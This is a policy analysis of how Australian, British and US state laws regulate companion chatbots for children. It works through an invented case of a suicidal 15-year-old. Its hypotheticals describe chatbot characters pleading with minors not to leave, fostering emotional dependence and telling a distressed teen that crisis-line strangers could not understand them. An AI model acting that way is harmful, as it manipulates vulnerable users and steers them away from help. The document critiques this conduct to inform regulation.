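A remedial direction is much more concrete. Under the draft, the Commissioner could order a company in writing to take specified action if she reasonably believed it was failing in its duty. For example, she might order a companion app to stop its characters pleading with minors who try to log off. This would turn the general duty into a rule precise enough for the company's engineers to implement, but the rule would bind only that company, and engineers at rival firms may not even know it exists.

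### Fines, lawsuits and the start date

The government originally proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, and the Greens' amendments raised it to 5 percent of global revenue. Information Age describes the maximum as A$109 million or up to 5 percent. The two figures are equal for a company with about A$2.2 billion in revenue. A companion app with A$20 million in annual revenue would face at most A$1 million under the percentage, but more than five times its revenue under the flat sum. If a court can impose whichever is larger, the percentage matters only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, and smaller companies face a higher maximum relative to their revenue.

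The Greens also secured a right for individuals to sue. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the version passed by the Senate included this right. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, points out that the original framework aimed to prevent harm and gave injured people no dedicated way to claim compensation.

This departs from the model that Woods and Perrin proposed, which left enforcement to the regulator. An Australian claiming damages will presumably have to connect the company's failure to their harm. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, writes that the changes could give people a clearer path to claims over "recognised psychological harm". If the courts limit claims to harm of that kind, a teenager who has lost touch with every friend but has no diagnosis may struggle to bring one.

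Judges hearing the lawsuits will also help decide what the duty means. The Commissioner might accept a certain kind of reminder, and a judge might decide three years later that it wasn't good enough. Companies would then have to satisfy both the Commissioner and the courts, and the courts would rule only after the companies had acted.

Under the September draft, the duty would begin 12 months after the Act received Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. On that timetable, companies would have until late 2027. The new regime replaces the existing industry codes and standards, according to Mallesons, and the draft repealed them on the day the duty began. Those codes and standards are more detailed than the duty, so unless the Commissioner has guidelines ready by that day, some companies will know less about what to do than they did before. The opposition, which calls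 the law censorship, has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election.

### The invented case under Australian law

Suppose the 15-year-old who writes that they no longer want to be here lives in Sydney, and the duty is in force. Some questions have fairly clear answers. The law covers the companion app. The character must not urge the teenager to die, because encouraging suicide is on the list of serious harms. The provider should have considered suicidal users in its risk assessment, because that risk is foreseeable, and should have acted to reduce it.

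The law doesn't specify what the character should write next. The message might be about suicide, or about a school, a family or a town. The character could stay in its role and gently ask what "here" means, or the software could drop the role and show a helpline number. The teenager might feel rejected if the role is dropped, but staying in it risks treating an emergency as fiction. A developer can't tell which to choose from the words "appropriate" and "reasonably practicable", and a clinician might well want to know more about the teenager before answering.

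Suppose the character misses the meaning and replies that they should run away to the mountains together. It has not encouraged suicide or anything else on the lists. A regulator could use the catch-all for conduct that may cause serious harm to a child, but it would probably do better to examine the system that produced the reply than the reply itself. It could ask whether the provider had any way to detect an ambiguous message like this one, and whether it had tested that method on conversations in character, where people often say dramatic things they don't mean. A provider with no good answers has failed to take effective measures, even if no one can prove what the ideal reply would have been.

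The months of nightly conversation are harder to judge. If the character has told the teenager that it loves them and that they need no one else, Chaney's amendment seems to apply. If it has only been kind and always available, the outcome depends on what has happened to the teenager's friendships, which the company may know nothing about. The duty gives the company a good reason to look for signs of withdrawal, but doesn't specify how closely it should watch a child's private conversations to find them.

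### Guidelines or a safe harbor

Britain uses codes of practice to fill the gaps in its online safety duties. Section 49 of the Online Safety Act creates a safe harbor by treating a provider as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that Ofcom's code recommends for that duty. A provider may use other measures, but it then has to keep a record of what it did and show that those measures satisfy the duty, so most companies will find it easier to follow the code.

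This helps developers a lot, because they can read the code, list the tasks it requires, and be reasonably confident that completing them amounts to compliance. Australian guidelines, at least as drafted, offer advice but no such protection. A company that followed all of them could still face a direction, a fine or a lawsuit.

However, a code may not protect users from harms it doesn't address. Suppose Ofcom eventually recommends that companion apps display a helpline, offer a button for complaints and remind users to take breaks. A provider does all three, but its characters keep telling teenagers how much they suffer when the teenagers leave them alone. If the code doesn't cover emotional pressure, the company may be safe from enforcement while causing the harm that originally worried people. Ofcom can revise the code, but it must first notice the problem, consult and obtain approval,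 and the company has little legal reason to act in the meantime.

Codes also tend to expand one kind of content at a time. Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation* describes Ofcom's proposal that services should control children's access to both kinds of content more closely. A social network can do this by showing gloomy posts to fewer children, but it is much less clear what a chatbot should do when a child brings up depression. If the chatbot avoids the subject, it will fail the children who most need to discuss it.

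For chatbots, neither model is satisfactory on its own. Australia could attach a limited safe harbor to particular tasks, such as an approved way of testing crisis responses, and keep the wider duty for everything else. A company would have certainty where regulators know what to specify, but it couldn't use compliance on those tasks to defend a manipulative chatbot character.

### The case for leaving the duty open

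Fraser and colleagues, who propose an open-ended duty, would resist making a safe harbor too generous. Their case rests partly on the power that companion chatbot companies hold over people's intimate lives and partly on harms that no one can list in advance.

A company that runs a companion chatbot has unusual power over its users. It decides what the companion remembers, how affectionate it is, when it sends a message first, and whether it exists next month. A user who has confided in the companion for a year can't take the relationship to a competitor. The company could move that year of shared memories behind a more expensive subscription and have the companion ask the user to pay. The request isn't a user's post and contains no illegal or listed material, but it uses the user's attachment to extract money from them. A broad duty of care could cover this practice even if the legislature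 hadn't anticipated it.

This argument strongly supports having an open-ended duty, but it is weaker support for relying on that duty alone. A company that doesn't want to cause harm still has to decide what its characters say, and "do not abuse your power over intimacy" gives it little guidance. Small firms are also less able to work out what the duty requires. A firm with 200 lawyers can commission studies and negotiate with the regulator, while a six-person firm will copy what it can or leave the market. The open duty works best for conduct that almost everyone would recognise as exploitative once they saw it, and least well for close calls about tone.

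European Union law covers unlisted conduct more narrowly. Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as those due to age, in ways that materially distort people's behavior and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't name specific features such as feeds or notifications, so it can apply to a chatbot's persona as easily as to an algorithm. But a regulator has to establish the manipulation or exploitation, the distortion, and the actual or likely harm. That is much harder than showing that a company took too little care, and most of the slow harms of chatbot companionship would probably not meet the test.

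### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal duty of care for chatbots. The best-known proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, but a December 2025 House version left out the duty of care.

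The Senate text has the same origins as Australia's list of features. It covers services built around user-generated content, along with video games, messaging and streaming, and its examples of design features include infinite scrolling and autoplay. A standalone companion chatbot would be hard to fit into it. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, released a discussion draft of a national AI law that would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to their users. That duty would cover chatbot developers, but it leaves nearly all of the detail to whoever enforces it.

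Supporters were still arguing for a statutory duty of care at the end of November. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for codified duties in place of voluntary commitments. It opens with allegations that products from the companion chatbot company Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides. These allegations explain why the idea has political force.

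Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes a more sceptical view. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This approach would give developers clearer instructions than a general duty does. However, a harm that develops over months of private conversation may take years to document, and children will be using the products in the meantime.

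## Age-appropriate design codes and their treatment in court

Britain was using data protection law to regulate how online services treat children three years before it passed the Online Safety Act. Its age-appropriate design code requires firms to design a service with children's interests in mind if children are likely to use it. Such a code applies to a companion app even if its users can't share anything or search the web, because an app that stores what a teenager tells it is handling personal data. California copied the British code in 2022, and the lawsuit that followed has become a leading American test of how vague a design duty can be.

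### How Britain's Children's Code works

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in Britain, to write a code for online services "likely to be accessed by children". The Commissioner's office, the ICO, set out 15 standards in *Age appropriate design*, usually known as the Children's Code, which came into force in September 2020. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the Commissioner must take the Code into account when deciding whether a service has met its data protection obligations. Departing from a standard doesn't in itself break the law, but it makes it harder for a firm to show that it has complied.

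Coverage depends on who is likely to use the service, however the firm markets it. Many children told Ofcom that they use chatbots, so the provider of a large general-purpose assistant would find it hard to argue that children are unlikely to use it.

The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design, which sounds much like a duty of care. But the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* explains it in terms of data, telling firms to make sure they don't use children's data against the children's interests. Another standard requires high-privacy settings by default, unless the firm has a compelling reason not to use them. Firms must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any risky use of personal data, which is a written study of what the firm will do with the data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong for the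 people concerned, and how it will reduce those risks.

### Memory, persona, notifications and long sessions

The data minimisation standard matters most for a chatbot's memory. A firm should collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of the service that a child is actively and knowingly using, and should give the child separate choices about those parts. A chatbot that promises to remember last week's quarrel needs some record of it. The firm would find it harder to justify keeping every message for years when a short summary would do, and it should probably offer a way to turn memory off. The standard doesn't govern how the chatbot uses a memory that the firm may lawfully keep, so if the stored summary notes that a boy is lonely, the chatbot can bring up his loneliness every night.

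The Code applies to a persona mainly through its standard on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's preferences or behavior. Under that standard, firms should leave profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to turn it on. If a persona learns that a girl responds to praise and praises her more, the provider is probably profiling her. The standard doesn't apply to a persona that flatters everyone equally, because that involves no profile.

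Under the standard most relevant to notifications, firms should not use children's data in ways that have been shown to harm their wellbeing. The ICO's guidance on this standard mentions notifications among the features that keep users engaged. Suppose a chatbot character messages a 13-year-old at eleven at night to ask how her maths test went. The firm is using what she said earlier to bring her back, so the standard could apply, but only if this use of data has been shown to be harmful. There is still little evidence about companion chatbots. A generic "come and chat" message sent to every user at the same hour may keep her up just as late, but it uses almost no personal data.

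The ICO's standard on nudging may not cover a chatbot's attempts to prolong a session. *Nudge techniques* warns firms against exploiting "human affirmation needs", as some companions do, but the warning covers only nudges that lead children to give up more data or turn off privacy protections. A character that says "tell me a secret so I know you trust me" probably breaches the standard, but one that says "please don't go, I'll be lonely" has asked for neither data nor a change of settings. A regulator could argue that begging a child to stay amounts to asking for data, because every extra message is extra data. That argument isn't absurd, but it stretches a standard that the ICO wrote with buttons and pop-ups in mind.

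### The case of Snap's My AI

The ICO applied data protection law to a chatbot in 2023. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January of that year. It launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February and for all British users on 19 April. Users could give the bot a name and a personality, and it kept summaries of earlier conversations. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about 35.5 percent of My AI's daily British users before the general release were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5 percent of Snapchat's daily British users.

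The ICO asked informally to see Snap's risk assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and the ICO formally demanded it in May. All four versions of the assessment rated the risk to teenagers as high even after Snap's precautions, and marked that risk as "accepted". A firm that finds such a risk must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, and Snap hadn't. Snap later said that it had judged the risk to be medium, and that its team had copied the mistake from one version to the next without noticing. The ICO accepted this explanation, but remarked that Snap had missed an important error in four versions of a process it called rigorous.

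On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice alleging that Snap had not properly described what it did with people's data, considered the effect of using generative AI, assessed the risks to teenagers, or identified measures to deal with them. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) stressed that these findings were provisional. The proposed order would have required Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new assessment complied with the law. This would have shut down the chatbot in Britain. Italy's regulator had taken similar action against the companion app Replika earlier that year.

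Snap sent a fifth assessment less than seven weeks later. It identified seven risks, rated the likelihood and severity of each, and explained which alternative precautions Snap had rejected and why. The risks included that My AI might give harmful or misleading replies, and that teenagers might rely on it too much for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness". By November 2023, then, Snap had acknowledged in writing the kind of gradual harm that worries critics of companion chatbots.

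In May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's fifth assessment complied with the law. It issued no order and set no requirements for the chatbot's replies. Snap described several precautions that affected those replies. It told OpenAI's model when a user was under 18, so that the model would answer suitably on subjects such as alcohol. It also blocked replies containing certain terms, sent vetted self-help material in response to certain queries, and made the bot refuse to write essays. The ICO treated the precautions for teenagers as evidence that Snap had thought about the risks, but didn't report testing whether they worked. Not all of the precautions resulted from the case, because Snap had told the ICO in July 2023, before the preliminary notice, that it was already passing on whether a user's stated age was 13 to 17.

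The ICO also made no finding on whether Snap was right, or even reasonable, to conclude that people would be "more tentative" about sharing sensitive information with My AI than with older search services. That is an odd conclusion about a product intended, according to one of Snap's own documents, to act as an "AI best friend". The decision cites a High Court ruling that an assessment must show reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is "demonstrably false" or clearly lacking. A firm could pass that test with a chatbot that answered the invented 15-year-old badly, or fail it with an excellent chatbot if its assessment gave only one-word risk ratings.

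Still, the ICO got a company to examine the effect of its chatbot, My AI, on teenagers within months of launch, without waiting for an injury. In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring the chatbot.

British law has since moved a little closer to regulating what chatbots say to children. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a Northern Irish guide for businesses, describes a duty that began on 5 February 2026. Services that children are likely to use must take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing their technical and organisational measures. One of these matters is how children can best be "protected and supported when using the services", according to the legal site Mondaq's summary of the ICO's updated guidance. Those words could cover how a chatbot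 talks to a child in distress, but they appear in a data protection law, and a firm would argue that the duty covers only measures for handling data.

### California's version

California's legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modeled on the British code, in 2022, as Courthouse News notes. Its penalties followed a formula much more closely than Britain's did. The state could seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent design choice affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $25 million.

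NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. It has since won two preliminary injunctions, which suspend a law while the case continues. California appealed both times, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, cut the injunctions back. The latest ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), dated 12 March, left the main provisions as follows.

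| Provision | What it asked of firms | Position after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Assess and reduce risks to children, including exposure to harmful content | Blocked as a likely violation of free speech |
| Limits on data use | Avoid uses "materially detrimental" to a child, and justify others by children's "best interests" | Blocked as vague |
| Ban on dark patterns | Avoid manipulative interfaces that lead children to give up data or harm themselves | Blocked as vague |
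| Age estimation | Estimate users' ages, or give everyone the protections due to children | Injunction lifted and question returned to the lower court |
| Time to fix violations | Correct a violation within 90 days of notice to avoid a penalty | Blocked along with the risk reports |

Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. NetChoice counted five of the six provisions at issue as still blocked, while EPIC, an advocacy group that supports the Act, titled its response *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*. The lower court must now decide, among other things, whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the Act without the 90-day period. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California agreed not to enforce the Act during an earlier round of the case, and that it may stay unenforced for some time.

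### Why the court blocked the risk reports

California's risk reports resembled the British impact assessments, but the Act also required firms to consider whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2024 that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The court rejected the state's argument that it was regulating data management, because the factors firms had to address "require consideration of content or proxies for content". Firms also had to give an opinion on whether their own services might harm children, and the Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech.

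The ruling had support outside the industry. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California objected that the Act had deputised private companies to censor "harmful" content, but welcomed the court's view that ordinary privacy protections are often constitutional.

Losing the impact assessment is a serious setback for regulating chatbots. It was the only instrument the ICO used against Snap, and Australia's new duty also starts from a written assessment of risks. An American legislature could probably still require a report on how long a companion app keeps children's messages and who can read them. A report on whether conversations with the app's characters might leave a child isolated would be far more useful, but it is much closer to what the court blocked.

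### Vagueness doctrine

American courts can strike down a law as too vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. They apply this test more strictly where speech is involved, because people who are unsure what a law prohibits will say less than it allows. The doctrine limits how far a legislature can rely on a broad standard instead of a specific rule.

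California argued that "materially detrimental" to a child's health or "well-being" had a plain meaning, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser. The judges called these examples extreme and thought the difficult questions concerned "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings", on which the Act gave no guidance. The Act also referred to harm to "a child", so a firm with millions of young users might be liable if any one of them reacted badly.

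The state also couldn't rely on family law to define "best interests." A judge in a custody case considers one child and has a detailed record of that child's life, whereas a firm has to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. Finally, California argued that a firm was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the harm. The court found that this didn't help, because a firm can't know it is causing a harm that the law hasn't identified.

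The reasoning applies well to companion chatbots. Suppose one 14-year-old stays up until 2 a.m. talking to a character, while another falls asleep more easily because the same character calms her. A provider that learns of both cannot tell from the Act whether it has to change anything.

However, the ruling doesn't rule out every general duty. American courts routinely apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases. California's text was weak because it left the harm undefined. A duty to take reasonable care against named harms, such as suicide or eating disorders, would probably be easier to defend in court. The doctrine is also American, and no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament because a term such as "best interests" is hard to apply.

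### When a design rule becomes a rule about speech

Many laws about websites affect speech in some way, so American courts first ask whether a rule affects expression at all and, if it does, whether it depends on the topic or message. If it does depend on either, it faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and few laws survive that test. Courts apply an easier test to rules that affect expression regardless of its content.

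In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) blocked the whole Act because of its test for which firms are covered. The judge reasoned that a firm can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without evaluating its content, so every duty in the Act depended on content. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a firm can fall under the Act simply because its own data show many young users, which could be true of a ride-hailing or payment app that publishes nothing of interest to children. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law for everyone. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the challenger must set out the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh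 the rest, but NetChoice had discussed mainly companies that publish content.

Some features can fall outside speech protection. In August a federal judge refused to block a separate California statute that restricts personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A companion chatbot also reflects its user's interests, but it composes new sentences to do so, and a court might not find the comparison with a feed convincing.

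On this approach, a limit on how long a firm stores children's messages looks like ordinary data protection. A ban on sending minors notifications after midnight applies regardless of their content, so it would probably face the easier test. But a rule against chatbot characters telling a child they love her depends entirely on the message, and would face strict scrutiny if chatbot output counts as protected speech, which is still disputed.

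If drafters write "do not harm a child's well-being", a court may find the law too vague. If they fix this by listing what a chatbot must not say, a court may find that they are regulating content. They can avoid both problems by regulating storage, notifications and default settings, but much of the harm a companion chatbot can do comes from what it says.

### How the later state codes have fared

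Other states redrafted their codes with California's legal problems in mind. EPIC argues that the codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use the vague terms, so NetChoice can't easily use the March ruling against them. It adds that California could fix its own Act fairly easily, since "best interests of children" appears only in the exceptions. Holland & Knight, however, warns that the terms do appear in other states' codes and may open them to challenge.

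Results so far are mixed and mostly provisional. South Carolina's code took effect on 5 February 2026, and NetChoice sued four days later. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reported in June that no judge had blocked it. Maryland's code requires firms to consider children's best interests. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland 'Kids Code'* (2025) reports that a judge allowed a challenge to proceed but left the law in effect in the meantime. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) describes a June ruling that blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules. Those rules belonged to a separate social media law, and the ruling did not affect the state's design code.

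Vermont's code, due to take effect at the start of 2027, includes a duty of care based on how a firm's design and use of data affect minors. The state's attorney general is writing rules to fill in the details. CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, responded to the revised rules in November by asking for more time to comply, and NetChoice sued the same month. Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, reports that the complaint attacks both the duty of care and a requirement for "proportionate" age assurance. NetChoice says the rules neither define this requirement clearly nor provide a safe harbor for firms that choose one method over another. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* replies that courts have already rejected many of these arguments.

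NetChoice's complaint about the missing safe harbor deserves some sympathy. Vermont sensibly lets an official make a general duty more specific, but a company that receives revised rules in November can't rebuild much by January.

### Age assurance and its privacy cost

Every design code for children depends on some way of telling who is a child. A firm can ask users their age, infer it from their behavior, estimate it from a photograph of their face, or check an identity document. More reliable methods usually require more personal data, from adults as well as children, because a firm can't identify the children without checking everyone.

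The judge who blocked California's Act in 2025 feared that age estimation would create "a trove of sensitive data regarding children". The Ninth Circuit thought the judge had assumed too much. California had offered evidence of methods that needed no new data, and the Act let firms avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections due to children. Britain's Children's Code offers firms the same choice.

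Chatbot providers can often infer a user's age from what the user writes. Snap uses the lower of the age a user declares and the age its software infers. Inferring age spares users from handing over a passport, but doing so from conversations means analyzing private messages for a purpose the user may not expect.

How much it matters if an app misjudges a user's age depends on how it treats children differently from adults. If a companion app has 100,000 users, including 10,000 minors, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly, it will treat 500 children as adults and 4,500 adults as children. If the app only turns memory off by default for children, those adults can turn it on in a few seconds, and the firm needs no better proof of age. If the app refuses to discuss sex or self-harm with children, many of the 4,500 will want to prove they are adults, probably with a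 face scan or an identity document. The firm could then link a person's legal identity to a record of their most private conversations. Alternatively, the firm could give everyone the children's version or try to exclude minors entirely.

American courts have begun to distinguish between different uses of age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification for pornography sites, and wrote that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". The Ninth Circuit read that decision as leaving open how to treat age estimation that isn't a condition of seeing content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) addresses a stricter Virginia law, which required social media platforms to determine which users were under 16 and limit them to an hour a day. Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, reports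 that the judge blocked the law in February because age verification burdened the right of both adults and minors to see lawful speech.

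## Statutes that name the behavior required

A legislature can avoid some of the vagueness that troubled the Ninth Circuit by writing the required behavior into the statute. California has done this twice for companion chatbots. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, lists a few things a company must do. Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, lists many more for chatbots that children use. Both laws contain some precise rules, but they also contain requirements that depend on words such as "reasonable" and leave a developer guessing much as a general duty would.

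### California's SB 243, clause by clause

The first clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This is a standard, although it looks like a rule, because the company must judge what a reasonable person would believe. A company that offers a talking dragon could decide that nobody would be fooled and show no notice, but a company that offers a character called Emma, who complains about her job, could not safely do so.

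The second clause covers suicide and self-harm and protects users of every age. A company may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring a user to a crisis line if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the company must publish details of the protocol online. The referral notice is easy to build, but deciding which messages should trigger it is much harder, and the statute contains no further guidance on that.

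Three more duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. And it must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

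The last of these duties may not cover a chatbot that writes a long sexual story with a 14-year-old, because the chatbot has produced no image and may never have directly told the child to do anything. A company can also avoid all three duties by not knowing its users' ages, so an app that never asks for them is in a better position than one that does.

Companies must warn every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 2027, they must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts.

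The referral counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps have 100,000 users each, and one reports 4,000 referrals while the other reports 400. The second app may have happier users, or its software may miss nine out of ten distressed people. The statute requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but it doesn't require them to report the measurements. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required companies to count how often the chatbot brought up suicide. That count would have been more useful because it measures the chatbot's behavior rather than the users' state of mind. The same version would have required regular independent audits, and another California Legislature analysis describes a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement. The final text includes none of these provisions.

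Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters because a missed reminder rarely causes a loss that can be measured in money. The claimant must still show some injury, and the statute doesn't specify whether 50 missed reminders count as 50 violations or one.

### A harmful conversation that complies

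Suppose the 15-year-old in the invented case lives in Sacramento and has told the app their real age. They use the app every evening from 9:00 to 11:50. The app labels the character as AI. It never shows the three-hour reminder because no session lasts three hours, even though the teenager talks to the character for about 85 hours a month.

One night the teenager writes that they no longer want to be here. The company's software flags the message as possibly suicidal and displays a crisis line, as the statute requires. The teenager closes the notice. The character then tells the teenager that strangers on the phone could never understand them, that it would be heartbroken if they left, and that they should stay and talk until they feel better.

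The company has disclosed that the character is artificial, followed its protocol, and produced nothing sexual. The character's reply doesn't promote suicide or self-harm, so it probably isn't content the protocol has to prevent. The reply would still alarm a clinician because it discourages a child who may be at risk from calling for help. A lawyer for the family might argue that an adequate protocol would have stopped it. But beyond the referral, SB 243 sets no minimum quality for the protocol it requires.

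If the software had treated "here" as a reference to school, the teenager wouldn't have seen the crisis line either. The company would then have broken the law only if an ambiguous message counts as expressing suicidal thoughts, and a court might well find that it doesn't.

### New York's shorter list

New York's companion law, part of its General Business Law, has two main requirements. A company must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service when it detects them. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though it need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction.

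New York's notice requirement is a purer rule than California's because it applies regardless of the user's age or whether anyone would be misled. It also requires less, since the notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The Sacramento teenager would have been no safer under New York's law, because they already knew what the notice would have told them each evening, that the character wasn't human.

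### What Adam's Law adds

Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on the same day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The main chatbot bill, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

The law closes SB 243's loophole on age by requiring a company either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections due to children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an app will usually receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. Where that is impossible, as in a web browser, the company must meet a standard that the state's attorney general is still writing. The proposed version wouldn't accept a user's own statement of their age. According to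 Eichen and Leong, Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and its draft regulations would accept largely the same methods.

If a company admits children, it must start them on settings that only a parent can change. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults:

- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots
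- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with a partial exception for users aged 16 and 17

Older teenagers can keep past conversations and return to them, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. They can also have a chatbot that remembers them by default if the company adds controls, such as limits on long conversations, to stop its safety measures from weakening over time. At any age, the chatbot may use information needed to keep the child safe, so it can remember that a 13-year-old mentioned self-harm even if it doesn't keep other details about her.

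These defaults affect slow harms more directly than anything in SB 243. The 15-year-old's character would no longer remember last week's quarrel, send a message at eleven at night, or talk for almost three hours. But the daily limit allows 14 hours a week and applies separately to each company, so a teenager who uses apps from two companies can have 28. A child whose parent never links an account can't change the defaults. That protects children whose parents aren't paying attention, but it also restricts a 17-year-old who has good reasons for not involving a parent.

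The session limit could conflict with the crisis provisions. If the teenager writes the ambiguous message in the fifty-eighth minute, the company must end the session two minutes later, and the law has no express exception for a user in distress. A sensible company would keep the helpline on the screen, and would have a good argument for doing so because the law requires "timely in-service support".

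### The gap in the first half of 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own protections for children don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, as the text is written, California will have no statutory break reminders for children using companion chatbots and no replacement for SB 243's clause on sexual content. From January, companies will have to either determine users' ages or promise everyone protections that don't begin until July.

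The gap may make no practical difference, because SB 243's crisis protocol and general disclosure remain in force and a company that already has a reminder timer has little reason to remove it. The gap is still a strange result for a law meant to strengthen children's protection. A general duty of care would have continued to apply while the legislature revised the specific requirements.

### Fourteen named behaviors

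From July 2027, a company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. About half concern familiar harmful content or advice. The chatbot shouldn't encourage self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or harm to others. It shouldn't produce obscene or sexual abuse material, or try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a regulated medical device. It also shouldn't discourage the child from raising a health or safety concern with a professional or another suitable adult, which would cover the character's remark about strangers on the telephone.

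The rest concern how the chatbot conducts the relationship. It shouldn't:

- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
- claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
- present gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
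- use excessive praise or flattery
- encourage the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

This list is far more useful to developers than "take reasonable care" because they can turn most of it into instructions for the model and write test conversations for each item. The items also describe what the chatbot does, so no one has to show that the child lost friends as a result, which is the hardest thing to prove under Australia's amendment on emotional intimacy.

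Some items are much clearer than others. Two people reading a transcript would usually agree on whether a character asked for a gift to keep the relationship going, but they would often disagree about flattery, which the law prohibits only when it is "disproportionate to the context". If a tutor calls a correct answer brilliant, for example, that may be flattery for a confident pupil but encouragement for a struggling one.

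The item on emotional support is probably the most difficult. "You can always talk to me when you're sad" seems to encourage reliance, but a lonely child may need to hear something close to it. The company could have its chatbot listen kindly and also suggest talking to a parent or a friend. Training the chatbot to change the subject whenever a child is sad would make compliance easier to demonstrate, but it would let the child down. The law protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but that list doesn't clearly include ordinary sadness.

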